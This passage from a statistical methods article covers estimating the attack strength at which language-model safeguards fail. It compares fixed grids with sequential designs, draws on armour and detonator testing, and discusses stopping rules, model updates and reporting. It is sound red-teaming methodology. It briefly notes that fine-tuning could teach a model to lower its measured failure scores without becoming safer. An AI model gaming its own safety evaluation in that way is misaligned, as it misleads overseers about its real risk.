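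The remaining part appears when the deployment contains a rare, weak kind of prompt that the test set lacks. If one prompt in 5,000 is this kind, a test set of 1,000 has an 82 percent chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about 20. When the test set contains none, its ten highest scores come only from common prompts, and using a different number of scores or fitting a different curve cannot reveal the rare ones. Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts for each question from the same instruction, so their sets were probably more uniform than real traffic.

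Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model to make the forecast accurate. In a game where the model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. The forecast had much room to improve because they had deliberately included a rare, strong type of prompt that most test sets missed. Only someone who can train the model can use this method, and they warn that a model may learn to lower its scores without becoming safer.

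Angell and colleagues reported more accurate forecasts for unseen rewordings of harmful requests. However, they split the rewordings at random, so most requests had versions in both the test set and the simulated deployment. A random split rarely leaves a whole kind of request out of the test set.

Other ways of finding rare failures have different limitations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which runs a model on realistic prompts, becomes imprecise when failures are rare enough. Searching directly for extreme failures can find them, but doesn't estimate how likely an ordinary prompt is to cause one.

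A tester who knows which kinds of prompt a deployment will contain can sample each kind separately, including the rare ones, and make a forecast for each. In the example above, the tester could measure the weak kind's failure rate directly on 1,000 prompts of that kind, then weight it by one in 5,000 for the pooled curve. This method does not cover kinds of prompt that nobody has thought of.

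## Choosing between a fixed grid and a sequential design

Sequential designs save specimens, which matters when testing a device like a detonator that works only once. Language model testers often have no shortage of trials, because the same model can answer the same prompt a thousand times and a provider's servers can produce many of the answers at once. It may then be simpler to choose all the strengths in advance and run many trials at each.

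Suppose one tester runs 100 trials at each of ten strengths from 10 to 100 on model A from the first section (median 60, spread 20). Another tester runs 40 adaptive trials. The table is calculated as if all 40 adaptive trials happened exactly at the threshold in question, an assumption that favors the adaptive tester.

| | Grid, 1,000 trials | Adaptive, 40 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the median threshold | 1.1 | 4.0 |
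| Standard error of the 10 percent threshold | 1.7 | 5.4 |

The adaptive design's 40 trials estimate the median about as precisely as 72 grid trials, but the grid has 25 times as many trials as the adaptive design. The whole grid costs less than ten cents at the prices in the stress-testing paper described earlier (about $0.95 for 11,250 short outputs). If an answer takes ten seconds and the tester can run 100 at once, the grid takes under two minutes and the adaptive run takes almost seven.

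But the grid needs a sensible range. If the tester had no idea where the threshold was and used strengths of 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000, the failure rate would be 98 percent at the lowest strength and 100 percent at the rest. A thousand trials would show little except that the median is below 100. The results would also lack the overlap between refusals and failures that a curve fit needs.

### When trials are expensive

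Using fewer trials matters when each trial is slow. In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave engineering problems to 12 models and recorded how long each call took. With Claude Opus 4.8, 76 calls took 15.6 hours in total, or about 12 minutes each. They ran three calls at a time, and at that rate a grid of 1,000 calls would take 68 hours. A sequential design of 40 calls, run one after another, would take about eight hours. The grid would be as fast only if the tester could run 25 calls at once.

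Providers may not allow that many calls. When Yang and Wang started five sets of calls to GPT-6-Luna together, the provider's rate limit began rejecting most of them within two minutes, and 81 of the first 101 attempts failed. Their 86 calls to Gemini 4 Argon took eight days because of a usage quota, and they dropped the follow-up experiments on that model to save quota.

The case for a sequential design is even clearer for agents that work for hours on one task. If each run costs $20, a fixed grid of 1,000 trials costs $20,000, and a sequential design with 40 trials costs $800.

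Expert grading is also expensive, but it doesn't suit a design that needs a verdict before each new trial. At five minutes per output, an expert needs 83 hours for the grid and just over three for the adaptive run. But the adaptive run spreads those three hours over 40 separate gradings, and the test stops whenever the expert is busy. A tester who relies on expert grading should therefore send outputs in batches.

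### A coarse grid followed by batches

Batches also suit most ordinary tests, because two rounds can provide much of the benefit of a sequential design. The tester first runs a few trials at widely spaced strengths and fits a curve, then runs larger batches near the estimated threshold.

For model A's 10 percent threshold, the first round might be ten trials at each of the ten strengths from 10 to 100. This gives an estimate with a standard error of 5.3, which is precise enough to choose the next strengths. The second round might be 100 trials at each of 24, 34 and 44. The true threshold is about 34. The outer two strengths are there in case the first estimate is inaccurate, and they also help to check the curve's shape. Fitting a curve to all 400 trials gives a standard error of about 1.9. An evenly spaced grid would need about 740 trials to do as well.

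If the tester does not know even the order of magnitude of the strength at which the safeguard fails, the first round can test strengths that double from 2 to 1,024. On model A, the failure rate would be about 8 percent at 32 and 58 percent at 64, so 100 trials would be enough to find the right region. The tester could then run a second, narrower grid.

### Seven sequential methods for armour

A tester who does need a sequential design has many to choose from. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government, compared seven of them for armour testing, where tests rarely use more than 20 shots. Its study, *Ballistic Resistance Testing Techniques* by Johnson, Freeman and colleagues, simulated tests of 20 and 40 shots and estimated V50 and V10, the speeds at which half and a tenth of projectiles penetrate (x_0.5 and x_0.1 in the notation used here).

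The true V50 was 2,400 feet per second, with a spread of 75 or 150. The simulated tester's initial guess at V50 was either right or two spreads off, and the initial guess at the spread was between a third and three times the true value. The actual speed of each shot differed from the intended speed by up to 10 feet per second. Combining these conditions with the seven methods gave 336 cases, and the researchers simulated each case 1,000 times. They fitted a probit curve at the end of every test, regardless of the method.

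Averaged over all cases, the median errors at the two speeds were roughly 20 to 30 feet per second. The table ranks the methods by median error at V10, from smallest to largest.

| Rank at V10 | Method | Median error at V50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joseph's version of Robbins-Monro | Among the two largest |
| 2 | Delayed Robbins-Monro, which starts shrinking its steps later | Among the two largest |
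| 3 | 3pod | Among the four smallest |
| 4 | k-in-a-row staircase | In between |
| 5 | Langlie | Among the four smallest |
| 6 | Neyer | Among the four smallest |
| 7 | Up-and-down staircase | Among the four smallest |

The methods that did best at V10 did worst at V50, because they place few shots near the median. 3pod was the only method in the top half of both rankings. It was also less sensitive to bad starting guesses than delayed Robbins-Monro, and Johnson and colleagues judged it the most robust choice for estimating more than one threshold. The k-in-a-row staircase failed badly when the guess at the spread was twice the true value, because its steps were then too large for it to settle at V10.

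A ranking by median error leaves out how widely the estimates scatter, so a highly ranked method could still be far off in a single test. In the institute's later tutorial, Johnson and colleagues describe 3pod as best for robustness to "model misspecification", but the simulations varied only the starting guesses. The true and fitted curves were both probit, so the comparison did not test how the methods perform when the assumed shape is wrong.

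Some of the results may not carry over to language models. Delayed Robbins-Monro behaved erratically after 20 shots because its steps became smaller than the error in the projectile's speed. A tester can set a steering coefficient or a number of added tokens exactly, so this problem arises only if the steps become smaller than one token. The comparison also didn't include a fixed grid, which would have been a poor use of 20 armour plates. The results can therefore help a tester choose between sequential methods, but not decide whether to use one instead of a fixed grid.

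### A planned staircase that became a grid

Yang and Wang faced that decision when testing language models. They gave models problems about a loaded steel beam or a spinning turbine disk and asked for several engineering quantities. In half the problems, the load or speed was beyond the point where the beam would collapse or the disk would burst, so at least one quantity had no valid value and the model was supposed to answer "cannot solve". They varied how far these problems were beyond the limit, from 0.01 to 30 percent. The study tested whether models reject impossible designs, not whether they refuse harmful requests, but it has the same structure as a threshold test.

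The researchers planned an adaptive staircase, but after the first round of data they replaced it with a fixed grid for one model, Claude Fable 5.1. They gave no reason where they reported the change. One plausible reason is that every problem had to be new and two independent solvers had to confirm its limit. With a grid, they could prepare and freeze all the problems before the first call. For a staircase, they would have needed a stock of problems at every distance it might reach.

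The grid had five distances from 0.03 to 3 percent, with six impossible beams and six impossible disks at each, plus the same number of solvable ones. Fable 5.1 rejected none of the six impossible beams at 0.03 percent and all six at 0.1 percent. The median threshold on these beams seems to lie between 0.03 and 0.1 percent, but the grid cannot place it more precisely, and a fitted curve matched the results equally well with the threshold anywhere in that range. A second batch at 0.05 and 0.07 percent would have narrowed the range.

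A staircase would have spent most of its trials in that gap and estimated the threshold more precisely. But the estimate might have been misleading, because the sharp threshold did not hold for a different set of problems. On that set of 20 impossible beams, all at least 0.3 percent beyond the limit, Fable 5.1 missed five.

Other models had no threshold to find. Claude Opus 5 rejected only one of the same 20 beams, even though some were 30 percent beyond collapse. A staircase would have moved to the largest distance and stayed there. At the other extreme, three models rejected at least 69 of 70 impossible designs, at distances as small as 0.01 percent. Trials spread over the whole range show both patterns clearly.

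Some calls produced no answer, and the missing answers were not random. Gemini 4 Argon gave no answer on 15 of the 20 impossible beams but on only 4 of the 20 solvable ones, mostly because it ran out of time. Yang and Wang counted these as missed flaws. With a grid, a reader who disagrees can recount them, but in a staircase the rule for missing answers also determines the next strength, so a poor rule can make the rest of the run test the wrong strengths.

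### How adaptive choice affects the estimates

In a sequential design, the number of trials at a strength depends on the verdicts there, which biases the observed failure rates. Suppose the true failure rate at some strength is 50 percent, and the tester uses a staircase that moves down after one failure and up after two refusals. On a single visit, the tester sees one of three results:

| Verdicts | Probability | Observed failure rate |
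|---|---|---|
| Failure | 50% | 100% |
| Refusal, failure | 25% | 50% |
| Refusal, refusal | 25% | 0% |

The observed rate averages 62.5 percent. Pooling the trials from many such visits removes the bias, because the short visits that end in an immediate failure then count for less. But a single run may include only one or two visits to some strengths.

The ordinary up-and-down staircase has a related problem. At a strength above the median, a refusal sends the staircase higher, so it has to pass through the same strength again on the way back. A failure sends it toward the median, and it may not return before the test ends. An early refusal is therefore more likely to be diluted by further trials at that strength, while an early failure is more likely to remain the only result there. The observed failure rates tend to be too high above the median and, by the same argument, too low below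 it, so a curve plotted from them will be too steep.

The tester should fit a curve to the individual trials instead of to the rates. The usual standard errors are then sound with many trials, but may not be with 25. Teller, Steinberg and colleagues (2016), in *New Methods for Sensitivity Tests of Explosive Devices*, tested 27 detonators with a Bayesian sequential design. The standard probit analysis gave a 95 percent interval of 0.011 to 0.043 amps for the spread, and the Bayesian analysis gave 0.018 to 0.077. The Bayesian interval was wider, though it should have been narrower because it also used prior information. The researchers took this as a strong sign that large-sample formulas are unreliable in such small tests. Calculating the standard interval on a logarithmic scale helped somewhat.

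A tester can check an interval by simulation. They run the whole design, including the stopping rule, several thousand times on the fitted curve and count how often the interval contains the curve's true threshold.

### Deciding when to stop

An ordinary 95 percent interval assumes that the tester would have stopped at the same point whatever the results. If the tester calculates an interval at ten evenly spaced points during a test, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 19 percent. A tester who stops as soon as the interval looks good will often stop at one that misses the true value.

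Letting the results decide when to stop testing can greatly increase the chance of a false conclusion. Suppose a safeguard fails on exactly 10 percent of trials. A tester who plans 29 trials has a 4.7 percent chance of seeing no failures and wrongly concluding that the failure rate is below 10 percent. If the tester instead keeps going after each failure and reports the first 29 refusals in a row, the chance of reaching that conclusion within 300 trials is about 79 percent.

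Stopping once the interval is narrow enough can also cause trouble, because such a rule tends to stop when the spread is underestimated. The standard errors are proportional to the estimated spread, so a low estimate makes the interval narrower. When Teller and colleagues tested another 25 detonators from the same production lot with an ordinary staircase, the estimated spread was lower by chance, 0.0215 amps instead of 0.0268, so the staircase looked more precise than it was.

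The simplest remedy is to fix the number of trials before the first one. A tester who wants the freedom to stop early can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has a 95 percent chance of containing the true value at every point in the test. For s failures in n trials at one strength, the tester calculates the following ratio for each possible failure rate p:

R_n(p) = ∫₀¹ q^s (1 − q)^(n − s) dq / (p^s (1 − p)^(n − s))

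The ratio's numerator is the average likelihood of the results over all rates from 0 to 1, and its denominator is their likelihood if the rate is p. If p is the true rate, the ratio averages 1 after any number of trials. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of it ever reaching 20 to 1 in 20. The interval contains every p for which the ratio is still below 20.

This freedom requires more trials. After 100 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 7.3 percent, compared with 3.0 percent for a test whose length was fixed at 100 trials in advance. To show that the failure rate is below 1 percent, the tester needs 984 trials without a failure instead of 299. Giving low failure rates more weight in the numerator reduces the number of extra trials.

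The same method works when the strength changes from trial to trial. The tester replaces the denominator with the likelihood L(μ, σ) and the numerator with the average of that likelihood over a prior chosen before the test. The values of μ and σ for which the ratio is below 20 form a region that is valid for any sequential design and stopping rule, if the curve has the assumed shape.

### When strength and time change together

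When a test moves from weak inputs to strong ones, anything that changes during the test can look like an effect of strength, because the stronger inputs also come later. Suppose a tester tries model A at strengths of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, in that order, and after the trials at 40 the provider replaces it with a version whose median threshold is 20. The failure rates will be about 2, 16, 98, 100 and 100 percent. The tester will report a steep curve with a median near 50, which describes neither version.

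Yang and Wang may have encountered a change of this kind. Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 impossible disks in their first collection and 13 of 18 nine days later, with the same prompts. Claude Haiku 5.5 went from 12 to 17. If the trials were independent, the difference for Opus is 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance, while the difference for Haiku is 2.2. They had no dated version names for the models, so they could not rule out an update. They based their conclusions about answer formats only on experiments that ran side by side. The rate limit prevented this with GPT-6-Luna, so they ran the five versions of the test one after another over three hours.

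With a fixed grid, the tester can run all the trials in random order, so an update during testing affects every strength about equally. It still distorts the curve, but it cannot create a false step at one strength. Comparing the first half of the trials with the second half may reveal the update.

The tester cannot choose the order of trials in a sequential design, because earlier results determine each input strength, but can alternate between two runs. Teller and colleagues alternated between the Bayesian design and the staircase, assigning the detonators at random. The two estimates of the median were 1.192 and 1.182 amps, less than one standard error apart. In a safeguard test, if both runs drift in the same direction at the same time, that suggests the model has changed.

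Another check is to mix in control trials at one constant strength, but a short adaptive run has too few trials for this. With 40 control trials at model A's median in each half of the test, the failure rate has to change by 22 percentage points between halves to reach two standard errors. That corresponds to a shift of nearly 12 in the median threshold.

Earlier trials can also affect later ones through a shared conversation or a memory feature, so each trial needs a new conversation with any memory feature turned off.

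Starting a new conversation does not stop earlier requests from affecting later ones if the provider monitors the whole account. After a tester sends hundreds of harmful requests, the provider might treat later ones more strictly. A staircase would raise the strength in response to the extra refusals, and the tester would report a higher threshold than an ordinary user's first request would face. The tester should ask the provider how it treats the test account. If monitoring is part of the safeguard, new and flagged accounts have separate thresholds, and both may be worth measuring. A rate-limit error is not a refusal, so the testing software should repeat the trial instead of recording a verdict.

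### What a report should state

A reader needs at least the following to interpret a threshold:

- the model and version, the dates of the test, the system prompt and the temperature
- what the input strength measures, its unit, and the range tested
- the target failure rate p, and whether the threshold applies to one prompt or to a pool of prompts
- the number of prompts and how the tester chose them
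- what counts as a failure, who or what judged it, the judge's error rates, and how the tester treated missing or garbled outputs
- the failure rate at zero strength and the refusal rate on harmless prompts
- the design, including the starting strength, the step sizes and the stopping rule, with any change of plan and the reason for it
- the number of trials and failures at each strength
- the estimated threshold with its interval, the curve fitted, and whether the threshold lies inside the tested range
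- whether each trial used a new conversation, the order of the trials, and the results of any control trials

For a sequential design, the tester should also publish every trial in order, with its time, strength and verdict. Totals are enough to refit a curve, but a reader needs the order to check whether the tester followed the stated rule and whether the model changed during testing.
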